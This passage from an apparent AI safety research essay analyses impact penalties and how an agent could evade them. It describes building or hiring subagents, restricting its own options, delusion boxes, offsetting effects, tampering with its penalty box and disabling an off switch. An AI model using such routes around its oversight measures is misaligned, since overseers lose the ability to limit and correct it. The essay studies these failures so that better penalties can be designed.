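Wang tested whether improving an agent's tools reduces its errors, and by how much. The experiments changed only what the tool offered the agent, keeping the task, software, fault and model the same. Wang ran them with Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Letting the agent check the outcome against the actual state of the software reduced the rate of false claims about the result by 27.8 percentage points. Tools with safeguards for uncertain outcomes reduced the rate of duplicated effects by 56.9 points. Wang triggered the faults deliberately, so the figures don't measure how common such failures are in practice.

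The smaller of these improvements matters more here. Many of the safeguards make a repeated request harmless, so the agent can try again without knowing what happened the first time. This protects a customer from paying twice, but it doesn't show whether the world has left its starting state. Checking the outcome does show this, though how much checking helped varied a good deal between models.

Providers of public tools declare little about their tools' effects. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to software. Providers can give four yes-or-no hints about a tool: whether it only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it deals with the outside world. About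 26% of the tools had no hints at all, or 47% when one publisher that accounted for 45% of the collection was excluded. The hint about destruction is meaningful only for tools that do more than read, and only 12.9% of tools had a meaningful one.

Even a full set of hints would not provide a starting-state test, because none of them lets the agent check later whether a particular call took effect. A 2025 revision of the standard added a reference number that the agent can use to check on a long task, but the reply containing this number can get lost too. Trofimov and Novikov read the tools' descriptions without calling the tools, so some tools may be safer or easier to check than their descriptions indicate.

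They also describe effects that no tool could report. For example, an agent sends a supplier an offer and withdraws it after the supplier has already acted on it. The agent's software cannot observe the supplier's action, and withdrawing the offer does not undo it. An agent could get a subagent in this way by hiring a firm, and the records under the designer's control might show only one email.

One way around these difficulties is to monitor the agent's actions instead of changes in the world. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office with 18 tools, each labelled with whether it reads, writes or destroys records and which records it touches. A program can then replay the agent's tool calls and check them against rules, such as asking the user before deleting anything, without a person or another model to judge them. To recognise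 the starting state, the program would check whether the agent has made any call that writes. Changes made by a clock or a colleague would not affect the result, which solves the problem of the world changing without the agent.

The test would be only as reliable as the declarations. Kovalenko and Redchych wrote all of their declarations themselves, whereas providers of public tools declare far less. A declaration also covers what a call does, but not necessarily what a program does after the call starts it. For example, a call that sets up a nightly job might truthfully declare only that it writes one line to a schedule.

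Osogami also prefers actions to states, because the developer knows in advance which actions an agent can take and the agent can observe its own. Osogami proposes limiting how long a sequence of actions an agent may take without human involvement, and extending the limit only gradually from lengths that have proved very safe. In the corridor, however, the agent takes ten actions to build the subagent and then does nothing. A limit on the agent's own actions would allow this more readily than a hundred steps of walking. To prevent it, the regulator would have to count the subagent's actions too, which requires knowing that they belong to a subagent.

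## Could a penalty recognise subagents, and would that suffice?

A designer could try to penalise the combined power of an agent and its subagent directly. In Armstrong's world with the red and blue buttons, the penalty includes the agent's attainable utility of 0.663 but not the 0.95 of the subagent beside the red button. To also include the subagent's figure, a program has to find the subagent and work out what the subagent could do if it behaved differently.

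Armstrong's example of a boulder shows why this is hard. Suppose the blue button responds to weight, and the agent sends a boulder down the short corridor instead of a robot. The boulder rolls past the red button and presses the blue one, just as the robot would have. Its attainable utility for the red button would be what it could collect if it decided to turn south, but a boulder can't make decisions. Armstrong doubts that the robot differs from the boulder in this respect. The boulder goes straight because of its momentum and the robot because of its fixed program, but the laws of physics determine both paths.

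The size of the penalty therefore depends on which alternatives the designer allows. If the boulder and the robot can each do only what they will do, neither adds to the agent's power, and the penalty is zero. If each can turn south, both have an attainable utility of 0.95, and the penalty is 0.287β. To penalise the robot but not the boulder, the designer needs a rule that allows the alternative only for the robot. It isn't clear that the designer should want such a rule, since the boulder does the same job.

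### Measuring information processing

In an earlier, preliminary post, Armstrong tried to define subagents by how much information they process. In his example, an AI wants a paperclip that lies behind one of a hundred doors, and opening any door permanently seals the others. Somebody will announce the right door only after the AI has gone to sleep, so the AI programs a simple robot to open a door for it. A robot that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time, while one that listens to the announcement always succeeds. Armstrong hoped to turn such differences into a scale, with preset actions, such as picking a random door, at the bottom and a robot under the AI's full control at the top.

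He then added a guard who tries to stop the robot. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without knowing where he is. A robot with a cannon has to see where the guard is standing, and an unarmed robot has to persuade him, which takes far more information processing. The bomb therefore ranks lowest on the scale even though it does the most harm. A limit on information processing would give the AI a reason to choose it. The scale would also miss the hard-wired robot in the button world, because the agent knows the layout in advance and the robot has nothing to find out. Armstrong thought the idea would probably fail without something more.

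He also gave an example of how an agent could exploit an imperfect definition. A designer might try to rule out subagents by requiring that the AI have little influence on the world if it stops running. The AI then has a reason to build powerful subagents that would undo their own work if anyone destroyed the AI. These subagents would satisfy the requirement but keep all their influence while the AI ran.

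### Formal tests of agency

Several researchers have proposed more precise tests of whether something is an agent. They didn't develop these tests for impact penalties, but someone designing a penalty could try each one on the boulder, the hard-wired robot and a human bystander.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. If it is a device, it follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs. If it is an agent, it pursues a goal, with occasional mistakes. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

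P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the behaviour averaged over a list of candidate goals, and M_d is its probability averaged over possible rules. In their experiments, a triangle moved around a gridworld with four coloured balloons, which served as the candidate goals. When the triangle ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, it was almost certainly a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the probability that it was an agent was about 0.999. It even came out as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

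The boulder also goes straight to its target. We can put its nine moves into the formulas from these experiments, with the blue button as one of four goals and the same view ahead at every step. M_g is then about 1/40 and M_d is 1/220, so the probability that the boulder is an agent is about 0.85. Orseau and colleagues use a falling stone as an example of something that physics explains better. A designer who had thought of boulders could add a rule for objects that keep rolling, and if this rule had half the prior weight among devices, the probability would fall to about 0.05. The hard-wired robot makes the same nine moves, so it would have the same probability as the boulder with or without the rule.

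A subagent pursues the agent's goal, which the designer knows and can put on the list. But somebody still has to mark off the system and specify its inputs and outputs. The test also needs behaviour, so a program would have to watch the subagent or simulate it. A subagent that hasn't acted yet provides no evidence.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change how it chooses its actions if those actions had different effects. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. To apply the definition, an experimenter changes how some part of the world works, lets the system learn of the change, and checks whether its decision rule changes too. A mouse that goes right because the cheese is usually there will start going left if the cheese moves.

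If somebody moved the blue button to the other end of the corridor, the boulder and the hard-wired robot would carry on as before, so neither is an agent by this definition. But an agent that knew about the move would have pushed the boulder the other way, or written a different program for the robot. Kenton and colleagues reason similarly about thermostats. If heaters began to cool rooms, an existing thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. This seems the most sensible treatment of the boulder, because it puts the agency with whoever set the boulder rolling. But a designer who wants to penalise combined power needs to know what the boulder could have done, and this definition doesn't provide that.

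Human bystanders pass this test easily, since an experimenter can tell them what has changed. But in one example where a human and a robot share a utility function, the algorithm attributes all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues hope to correct this error. It might help a designer who wanted to treat an agent and its subagent as one, but the algorithm would also merge the agent with a colleague who happened to want the same thing.

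The experimenter has to choose the variables, know how to measure and change each one, and distinguish them from the mechanisms that govern them. The answer can depend on which variables are chosen. For example, if the model leaves out a decision, the algorithm labels the direct effects of that decision as decisions. These experiments are easy to run in a simulator. Outside one, computing a penalty would require knowing how each possible subagent would behave if the buttons were somewhere else.

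MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that this method relies on hand-labelled mechanisms and gives only yes-or-no answers. They instead measure how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random. A mouse that always goes to the cheese, which may be on its left or its right, scores ln 2, or 0.69. One that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

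The boulder's score depends on which alternatives the modeller lists. Suppose the blue button gives a reward only if something presses it within nine turns, so going straight is the only way to succeed. If the modeller lists four possible directions at each step, the boulder gets the maximum score of 9 ln 4, or about 12.5. If the modeller lists only the direction that momentum allows, the score is 9 ln 1, which is 0. The designer therefore has to answer Armstrong's question about what the boulder could have done. Empowerment measures how much a system's actions can affect what happens, and *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) similarly warns that mistaking outside structure for choice makes the measurement too high.

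In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) suggest that a system is an agent if and only if it has some empowerment and some plasticity. Plasticity is how far a system's observations can influence its actions. A robot that checks whether its maker has set off for the red button has some plasticity, as does a thermostat, but a robot that ignores its sensors has none. Before applying this test, the designer must decide which signals are actions and which are observations. Swapping the two turns the agent into the environment, and Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment.

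Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, set a stricter condition, which is that an agent's own activity must change the rules by which it processes information. This excludes systems that have a memory but follow fixed rules, as well as Rube Goldberg machines, however complicated. Armstrong's agent already hard-wires its subagent's program to keep its own attainable utility steady, so the subagent would fail this test without the agent having to do anything more.

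Someone has to make choices before applying any of these tests. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a common definition, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. A person holding a stick has at least two plausible boundaries. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C might have that temperature as its goal, and a rock might have the goal of rolling downhill. The argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. Kagan and colleagues object that this view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) supports a related point about beliefs, since an observer has to choose an interpretation before describing a system as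 making inferences.

A designer can write one set of choices into the penalty and get definite answers without settling this dispute. But the agent is looking for plans with a low penalty, so it will look for useful systems that those choices leave out. The table shows how each test treats the three cases.

| Test | Boulder | Hard-wired robot | Human bystander | Where a penalty could compute it |
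|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Depends on the rules listed for devices | Same as the boulder | Agent, if the person's goal is listed | A gridworld, once the subagent has moved |
| Kenton and colleagues | Agent only together with its maker | Agent only together with its maker | Agent | A simulator that allows experiments |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Depends on the alternatives listed | Depends on the alternatives listed | Goal-directed to some degree | A small causal model |
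| Abel and colleagues on plasticity | Not an agent if nothing can deflect it | Not an agent if it ignores its sensors | Agent | A world with few possible signals |
| Kagan and colleagues | Not an agent | Not an agent | Meets the condition | A device whose inner workings are known |

When a test gives a clear result, it tends to classify the bystander as an agent but not the hard-wired robot. A penalty based on that test would include the bystander's power and miss the subagent's.

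### Why people matter

A designer could avoid defining subagents by counting the power of everyone and everything, but the agent would then have a reason to hold people back. Suppose the penalty uses the inaction baseline and depends on how soon anyone could reach the red button. In the baseline, the agent could get there first, in 8 turns, so the figure is 0.663. The agent then opens a door for its task, which lets a bystander who was 20 turns from the button reach it in 3, and the figure rises to 0.857. The agent incurs a penalty of 0.194β on every turn until it shuts the door or gets in the person's way.

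Teaching people, curing them or lending them tools could trigger the same penalty. If the designer penalises losses as well as gains, the agent also has a reason not to weaken people. The penalty is then lowest when people stay exactly as capable as they would have been without the agent, even though a useful agent would often make them more capable.

The designer could exempt people, who are much easier to recognise than subagents. But the agent could then hire somebody, and an employee was one of Armstrong's examples of something that might count as a subagent.

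A commenter on Armstrong's posts raised the problem of people in a slightly different form. The commenter thought the loophole came from subtracting Qᵢ(s, noop), the value of doing nothing, and asked what would happen without that term. The agent would then have an incentive to stop any human from becoming too good at pursuing the auxiliary reward. The commenter concluded that the penalty has a loophole because it does not distinguish humans from subagents.

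To show how hard the distinction is, the commenter imagined that Carl, the son of Alice and Bob, breaks a vase. Who is responsible depends on many things, including Carl's age, and people decide such cases by a complicated set of rules. The commenter expected that a robust impact measure would also have to include specific facts about its environment.

Turner disagreed, saying that if the agent can observe the whole world, removing the term would stop people from optimising the reward. If the agent can observe only part of it, Turner thought the change might be a decent idea. Turner also called responsibility "a red herring" in impact measurement, and said there was already evidence that simple measures work in complex environments.

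Turner is right that attainable utility doesn't need a notion of responsibility to limit what one agent can do, but a subagent gets round that limit. To limit what the agent and subagent can do together, the designer has to decide whose abilities count as the agent's, which is similar to deciding how far Alice and Bob are to blame for Carl's vase. The gridworlds where Turner and colleagues tested their penalty don't help much here, because the agent had nothing from which to build a second agent.

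### Subagents that leave a record

Programmers now use "subagent" for something much easier to recognise. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a coding session in which a main agent, the orchestrator, launched four subagents at once to restructure part of a program. A designer could penalise the orchestrator for each launch without a theory of what counts as an agent.

A designer could find some of these subagents before the program runs. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes a way to identify from a program's source code which agents it declares, which tools they can use and which other agents each can hand work to. The method requires separate knowledge of each programming framework, because frameworks declare agents in different ways.

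Garg's orchestrator also keeps more control over its subagents than the maker of the subagent in Armstrong's argument does. It gives each subagent a task and gets a result back, so much of what the subagents can do would count towards its own attainable utility. Systems that the agent starts in some other way are harder cases. An agent with access to a command line could schedule an ordinary script to run every night, or send instructions to another company's model. Neither would appear in the orchestrator's list of launches, so a penalty on launches would make both more attractive.

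Nayebi's theorem about corrigible agents assumes a record of the same kind, and so assumes that something has already identified the subagents. In the model, an agent creates another through an explicit action, spawn(θ), where θ is the new agent's source code, weights or prompt. The state of the world then includes a list describing every active subagent. Nayebi also defines the spawn action so that each new agent inherits all five of its maker's utilities.

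An agent could assemble a robot from spare parts without using the spawn action. Nayebi's design still offers some protection, because its highest-ranked utility rewards the agent for waiting for a person's approval before it acts. That person would therefore see each step of the assembly, but would have to work out what the parts were for.

Nayebi also shows why it helps to define subagents in the model as inheriting safe values. If an attacker has overwritten an agent's values, no program can decide in every case whether the altered agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such a program would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. A designer who wanted to inspect arbitrary subagents, instead of making them inherit safe values, would face the same difficulty. It is feasible to check a fixed number of steps, but a subagent could violate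 corrigibility after the last one. The designer could still verify some programs, especially simple ones, because the theorem only rules out a method that works for all of them.

### Restricting itself instead

Even a perfect test for subagents would leave a way around the penalty. In the button world, the agent incurs a penalty in the short corridor because it could turn and step onto the red button. Armstrong points out that the agent could first make itself unable to turn while walking. It could then take the short corridor and press the blue button itself, without ever becoming more able to reach the red one.

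Attainable utility depends on what the agent could do, not on what it plans, so intending not to turn would make no difference. The agent has to remove the option, for example by locking its steering. Armstrong compares this to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to steer towards the sirens' singing. But the robot never intended to press the red button, so it gives up only an option it wouldn't have used.

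In that example the agent does become less capable, but the corridor with teleporters allows a more worrying version. The agent starts three moves from the red button, with an attainable utility of 72.9. Suppose it can fit itself with a lock that delays only its entry to the red button, and always by just enough to make the trip take three moves. It can then step onto the teleporter without changing its attainable utility. It jumps to the blue button on its third move, and from then on can go anywhere except the red button in a single move.

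The penalty stays at zero with either inaction baseline, even if the designer counts both gains and losses. A detector would find no subagent because there isn't one. Yet the agent has gained the power that the penalty was supposed to prevent, and lacks only the ability that the penalty measures. With several auxiliary rewards, the agent would need a suitable delay for each. That may be harder to arrange with locks than with a subagent, which Armstrong says allows very fine control over the restrictions.

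One commenter expected attainable utility to fail in problems of embedded agency, which arise because an agent is part of the world it acts on. The commenter asked whether Armstrong expected it to fail elsewhere. Armstrong said yes, and that subagent problems are "not cleanly separated from other problems". He gave the boulder and Odysseus as examples.

### Paying to lose options

Armstrong also calls this behaviour time-inconsistent, meaning that the agent would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later. He considers this a fault in most settings, because the agent can lose reward to the environment and get nothing in return.

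His example uses attainable utility with the stepwise baseline. A robot starts seven steps from a red button, which provides the only auxiliary reward. It can reach the blue button in 8 moves by passing within three steps of the red one, or in 46 moves by a route that goes up to 30 steps away from it. The robot can also make itself unable to move south for a fixed number of turns, as a free action. This greatly reduces its attainable utility because it must move south to reach the red button.

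Suppose the blue button is worth 115, the red button is worth 100, the discount factor is 0.9 and the block lasts 35 turns. Adding up the penalties without discounting them, as Armstrong does, gives:

| Plan | Task reward | Total penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the short route | 49.5 | 50.1 | −0.6 |
| Take the long route | 0.9 | 87.2 | −86.3 |
| Block south, then take the short route | 49.5 | 46.0 | 3.5 |

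Without the block, the robot does best to stay where it is, but with the block it takes the short route past the red button. It would give up as much as 3.5 in reward to obtain the block.

Armstrong states that blocking beats both of the other routes, but this depends on the discount factor. At 0.95, the robot incurs a penalty of 55.6 for blocking and only 31.8 for taking the short route unblocked, so the penalty for lost ability is large enough to discourage blocking. If the designer penalised only gains in ability, blocking would incur no penalty and would always benefit the robot on the short route.

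The other baselines have the same problem. In this world, the starting-state and inaction baselines both leave the robot seven steps from the red button forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot incurs a penalty of 25.1 for each turn it spends three steps away. It would therefore give up some reward to ensure it could never reach the red button in fewer than seven turns.

Krakovna replied that time-inconsistency points to a key problem in impact measurement. She thought that solving it without bringing back interference or offsetting would bring researchers much closer to dealing with subagents. Another commenter saw a possible benefit, because an agent might accept a narrow, specialised increase in power instead of a general one. This is reasonable if the restriction removes the dangerous abilities. The lock in the teleporter corridor instead restricts one harmless ability and leaves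 the agent free to use all the others.

Another comment questioned whether "time-inconsistent" is the right description. The penalty can be written as an ordinary reward that depends on the current state and action, and agents with such rewards are usually consistent over time. The inconsistency appears because Armstrong treats the block as outside the model of the world. If the designer adds a state variable that records whether the robot can move south, the robot's preferences become consistent. But its reward now depends on that variable, so it still has a reason to block itself.

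## Penalties designed to do without recognising subagents

A penalty can respond to what a subagent does without having to identify it as a subagent. The "twenty billion questions" measure compares facts about the world, so it covers a subagent's actions along with everything else the AI causes. A second proposal keeps attainable utility but defines the auxiliary rewards over states of the world. Turner later tried to remove the agent's reason for building a subagent by penalising the agent for becoming better at its own task.

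### Comparing worlds with and without the AI

The post *The mathematics of reduced impact* gave an early version of the first idea, using millions of questions. It starts from a problem with comparing whole worlds given X, again the event that the AI switches on, and given not-X. A complete description of a world includes whether the AI is running, so a world with a running AI is almost impossible given not-X, and a world without one is almost impossible given X. The comparison would therefore show an enormous difference even if the AI never did anything.

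Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by coarse graining, which means grouping together worlds that differ only in ways the designer is willing to ignore. The designer lists variables, such as the night-time brightness at the South Pole or the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and divides the range of each one into bins. If V_w is the list of values in world w, two worlds belong to the same cell when their lists match. One version of the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

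penalty = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not-X)|

Suppose the only variable is whether the Shanghai stock index closes outside its usual range this month. If the probability is 0.05 without the AI and 0.9 with it, the penalty is 0.85, whether the AI places the trades itself, writes a program to place them or talks a broker into placing them. X comes at the start of every chain of events that the AI sets off, so P(V_w | X) already includes the effects of any subagent it creates or any object it sets in motion, such as a boulder.

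The maximum works badly when there are many variables. Suppose the list has 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts, each with a probability of one half, and the AI makes one of them certain. Each cell started with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Half of the cells double in probability and the rest drop to zero, so no cell changes by more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the penalty is almost zero. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of the formula. As Armstrong describes it in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, the penalty compares the expected value of each variable, which avoids the problem because the fact that became certain contributes a difference of 0.5.

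The designer has to choose the variables but hardly has to define them. The closing numbers of the Shanghai exchange could be whatever signal comes down a particular wire. In a world without an exchange, the wire would carry noise, and that world would fall into some other cell. The designer therefore doesn't need to define a stock exchange, let alone a subagent. Nobody has to measure the variables either, since the AI only has to estimate how their probabilities would change.

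The AI's own electricity consumption is an unsuitable variable because it depends too directly on X. The whole county's consumption might work if the AI's share is small enough to be lost in the noise. The list of variables also has to be long and varied enough to catch the AI early, because an AI that had already taken over the world could set every variable to its expected value. Armstrong and Levinstein think each added variable makes this evasion much harder, since the AI has to satisfy all the constraints at once.

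Comparing probabilities also deals with small causes that have large effects by chance. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. If the AI could not have predicted this, the probability of Alice winning was the same with the AI as without it, and the penalty is zero. An AI that forecasts better would receive a larger penalty for serving the same breakfast.

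A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* expected such a measure to produce a high impact, because the AI would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel the butterfly effects of its own existence and push the world back towards the path it would have taken without the AI. Using probabilities answers part of this objection, because an AI that can't foresee how it has changed the weather has nothing to cancel. But the fixed baseline still encourages the AI to offset the effects it can foresee. On the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan gave the example of an AI that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

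The penalty also depends on the AI because the AI calculates it with its own probabilities. Armstrong and Levinstein worry about the AI modifying itself. If the designer's program defines those probabilities as the output of a particular box, the AI can reduce the penalty by tampering with the box.

### Letting useful work through

A useful result is also a change, and often a large one. The designer could start with a very large weight μ on the penalty, so that the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein don't consider this especially safe. The designer might lower μ a million times without any effect, and the next reduction might take the AI straight from inactivity to dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe setting in between. Just the news that the AI had done something could affect economic policy or the development of AI, so any action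 might count as a large impact.

They suggest exempting the AI's output instead. Suppose the AI sends a message O, and a random generator sends one if the AI never switches on, so that every possible message has some chance of appearing in both cases. The penalty then compares only worlds with the same message:

penalty = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | not-X, O)|

The effects of the message cancel, so the penalty covers only what the AI does by other means. Armstrong and Levinstein stress that the message can still be very dangerous. In particular, the exemption lets a subagent escape the penalty. Suppose the message O is the source code of a program, and whoever receives it runs it. In the comparison world, the generator happened to produce the same code, and the recipient ran that. The program's effects therefore appear in both worlds and cancel, however large they are.

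A narrower version exempts the intended result from the penalty. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random generator picks one if the AI is off. A year later, the owners announce whether the chosen stock did better than all the others. The penalty compares only worlds in which they announce that it did, which has a probability of 1/1000 without the AI. A world in which the AI gave good advice must therefore resemble one in which the generator made a lucky guess. A choice among a thousand stocks contains about ten bits of information, too little to encode a subagent's source code. But this method only works for tasks that somebody could have completed by luck.

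One proposal for a larger task, such as aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid, uses two AIs, Alice and Bob. Each is almost indifferent to what happens if the other is switched on. Alice therefore plans for a world in which Bob is off, where she can safely output the correct x-coordinate because the laser will miss without Bob's y-coordinate. Bob does the same with the y-coordinate. Both are in fact on, so the laser hits, and neither had a reason to do anything else drastic.

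This arrangement fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can see each other. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that each could write a subagent, which would learn a general concept of low impact from the case where the other AI is off and apply it when both are on. But the subagent might learn the rule "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on". That rule perfectly fits the case where the other AI is off, and they found no easy way to exclude such rules. The designer of a measure that doesn't need to recognise subagents would then depend on a subagent to get the work done. Armstrong later wrote in *Appendix* that his impact measures had worked only in narrow circumstances and needed tricks to produce anything useful.

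### Rewards for states of the world

Turner suggested replacing the auxiliary rewards with one for each state, which means the rewards no longer refer to the agent. The reward for a state g is 1 the first time the world is in g and 0 otherwise, regardless of who puts it there. But the attainable utility of this reward depends on how soon the agent could bring the world to g, which makes it the same as reachability. The value function therefore still refers to the agent, and a subagent that stands beside the red button and will walk past it still adds nothing to the penalty.

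The designer could instead score each reward by what will actually happen, which removes the agent from the value function without requiring a definition of a subagent. Armstrong and Levinstein describe such a penalty. It takes a large set of utility functions and finds the greatest difference that learning X would make to the expected value of any of them, even to someone who already knew many other facts. They suggest asking an AI to choose a set likely to include whatever people care about, but the set must leave out utility functions that depend directly on X. Because this measure uses expected rather than attainable values, it is another version of "twenty billion questions" and likewise does not limit unused power.

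A complete description of a state in the button world includes where the agent is standing and whether it has legs, so many of the single-state rewards are about the agent. It also records any subagent, which a designer might welcome, but the resulting penalty could be tiny. Suppose there are 1,000 states, γ is 0.95, and the agent can build the subagent in one step, after which the subagent can dismantle itself in one step on request. Compared with doing nothing, building the subagent brings the state with it one step closer and puts the state without it one step further away. Each of these changes the corresponding attainable utility by 0.05.

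If the subagent's program keeps the other 998 values unchanged, as Armstrong thinks a capable agent could often arrange, the average difference is 0.1/1000, or 0.0001. A harmless step to the side changes two values in the same way, and it usually also moves many other states closer or further away. The agent could therefore incur a smaller penalty for building a subagent than for taking the step. This is the best case for the agent, since it requires a subagent with a suitable response for every state.

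Turner noted that an agent that can't observe the whole world can only preserve what it believes it can reach. He later wrote that an agent could avoid penalties based on either random auxiliary rewards or relative reachability by using a "delusion box", a device that holds the agent's attainable utilities constant while the agent gains power. Such a device could serve the same purpose as a subagent without pursuing any goal, so a test for subagents might miss it.

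*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, May 2026) proposes the penalty Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|, which replaces attainable utilities with arbitrary scores qᵢ but keeps a baseline action, a₀.

### Turner's own-reward penalty

Turner's redesign, also from 2020, keeps every reference to the agent and changes the ability that the penalty measures. It begins with a single auxiliary reward, which is 1 for every step on which the agent is switched on. Staying on is a fairly good stand-in for power, because an agent that gathers resources or takes over the world usually becomes harder to switch off. With λ as the weight, the penalised reward is

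R(s, a) − λ · |Q_aux(s, a) − Q_aux(s, noop)| / Q_aux(s, noop)

Turner saw that a clever agent could defeat this penalty. It could build a machine that detects any attempt to pursue survival and then keeps the agent's chances of survival at their original level. The agent could then become far better at its task without any measured change in its ability to survive. Turner repaired the formula in four steps.

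The first replaces the auxiliary reward with the task reward R. An agent seeks power in order to do better at R, Turner reasoned, so a designer who penalises that improvement removes the motive. The penalty becomes

λ · |Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, noop)| / Q_R(s, noop)

But Q_R(s, a) includes the reward for the action itself, so the agent would incur a penalty simply for earning reward. The second step therefore counts only what the agent could earn afterwards. If s_a is the state after the action and s_n the state after a noop, the numerator becomes

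|E[V_R(s_a)] − E[V_R(s_n)]|

The third step changes the denominator. Turner thought that an agent could get from 0.5 to 0.9 of the greatest possible attainable utility by being useful and taking basic precautions, but that getting from 0.9 to 0.99 probably meant taking power away from people. Dividing by Q_R(s, noop) has the wrong effect, because it shrinks the penalty as the agent grows more powerful. Turner instead divides by V_R(s) − Q_R(s, noop), the amount the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step. If this is zero, doing nothing is already the best action, so the agent does nothing.

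The last step penalises only gains. A cautious way of doing a task often leaves the agent less able to earn R later, and Turner did not want to discourage that. The final equation is

R(s, a) − λ · max(E[V_R(s_a)] − E[V_R(s_n)], 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, noop))

The designer needs the task reward, a way to predict how well the agent could do at the task, and a default action. Turner thought that even a randomly chosen action would work as the default, unless it systematically helped the agent gain ability. By September 2021 Turner was less sure, and told AXRP that a good default should preserve the agent's ability to pursue whatever goal people give it later, but that this wasn't the full explanation. Some worlds have no such action, such as one where every move permanently closes off some options.

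### The off-switch test

Turner tried the final equation in the off-switch gridworld, where the model-free agent had failed with the original penalty. That agent disables the switch and finishes the level whenever λ is at most 1, because finishing earns a task reward of 1 but removes all the auxiliary rewards, which incurs a penalty of about λ.

With the final equation, the agent resists correction only when λ is at most 0.125. This equation no longer penalises the agent for finishing the level, but now does so for following the best route there. Eight penalties of λ would produce a threshold of roughly one eighth.

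A designer who starts with a large λ and lowers it gradually can therefore lower it further before the agent resists. But the agent can't do anything useful in that range, because if it leaves the switch alone, it runs out of time before reaching the goal. The test can't distinguish an agent that accepts correction from one that is too heavily penalised to act. Krakovna made a similar complaint and proposed a world with three possible behaviours: putting a strawberry on a plate, doing so while taking over the world, and doing nothing. A good penalty should produce the first behaviour at some value of λ, rather than switch directly between the other two.

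Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, showed why a direct switch is likely. Suppose the reward depends only on the state and the world is deterministic. For the best action under R,

V_R(s) − Q_R(s, noop) = γ · (V_R(s_a) − V_R(s_n))

so the fraction in the final equation is always 1/γ. The agent incurs λ/γ for every step on which it follows the best policy, as long as doing nothing would be worse, and the amount is the same whether the policy seizes power or waters a plant. Shah concluded that the total penalty for such a policy is infinite. With the usual discounting it is finite, at most λ/(γ(1 − γ)), but it still doesn't depend on how much power the policy gains.

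To see how this affects moderate plans, suppose γ is 0.95 and the starting state gives no reward. One step away is a state that gives a reward of 1 per turn, and one step beyond that is a state that gives 10 per turn. The agent can stay in any of the three states.

| Plan | Discounted task reward | Discounted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Stop at the first state | 19 | 1.05λ |
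| Go on to the second state | 181.5 | 2.05λ |

If λ is below about 88, the agent goes all the way, and if λ is higher, it does nothing. No value of λ makes it stop at the first state. The equation can produce restraint only if the modest option closes off the larger one. For example, reaching a dead end that gives 1 per turn would lower the agent's attainable utility and so incur no penalty, and the agent would choose it once λ exceeded about 79.

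Shah also doubted that the idea behind the equation was clear. Turner compared it to telling a factory manager to make plenty of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours, or switch to a steel that produced fewer defects. It is even harder to say what would count as getting better at a task such as curing cancer. Turner thought these were good questions and left them for later.

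### A subagent that adds nothing

Turner expected the first step to defeat Armstrong's argument. An agent could no longer use a subagent to keep its measured ability low while its real ability grew, because the two were now the same. The penalised reward is never more than R, so an agent that cannot earn much R cannot earn much penalised reward either. Turner asked why such an agent would build the subagent at all.

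One answer is that the agent may already be able to earn R, just not without a penalty. Turner mentioned in a footnote that what the agent can earn after penalties may still rise as far as V_R, but didn't think this was a big problem. It is a big problem in the corridor with teleporters. The agent can reach a teleporter in two moves and jump to the blue button on the third, so with γ at 0.95, V_R from the start is 0.95³, or 0.857. Doing this incurs a penalty of λ/0.95 on each move, which comes to about 3λ after discounting.

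The agent could instead spend 10 turns building a subagent, staying two moves from a teleporter throughout. V_R stays at 0.857, because the agent could still go to the button itself in three moves and the finished subagent is no faster. The penalty is zero on every turn, even though the subagent has meanwhile learned to teleport. The reward arrives after 13 turns and is worth 0.513. The agent prefers to build the subagent whenever λ is above about 0.11, and raising λ further strengthens that preference.

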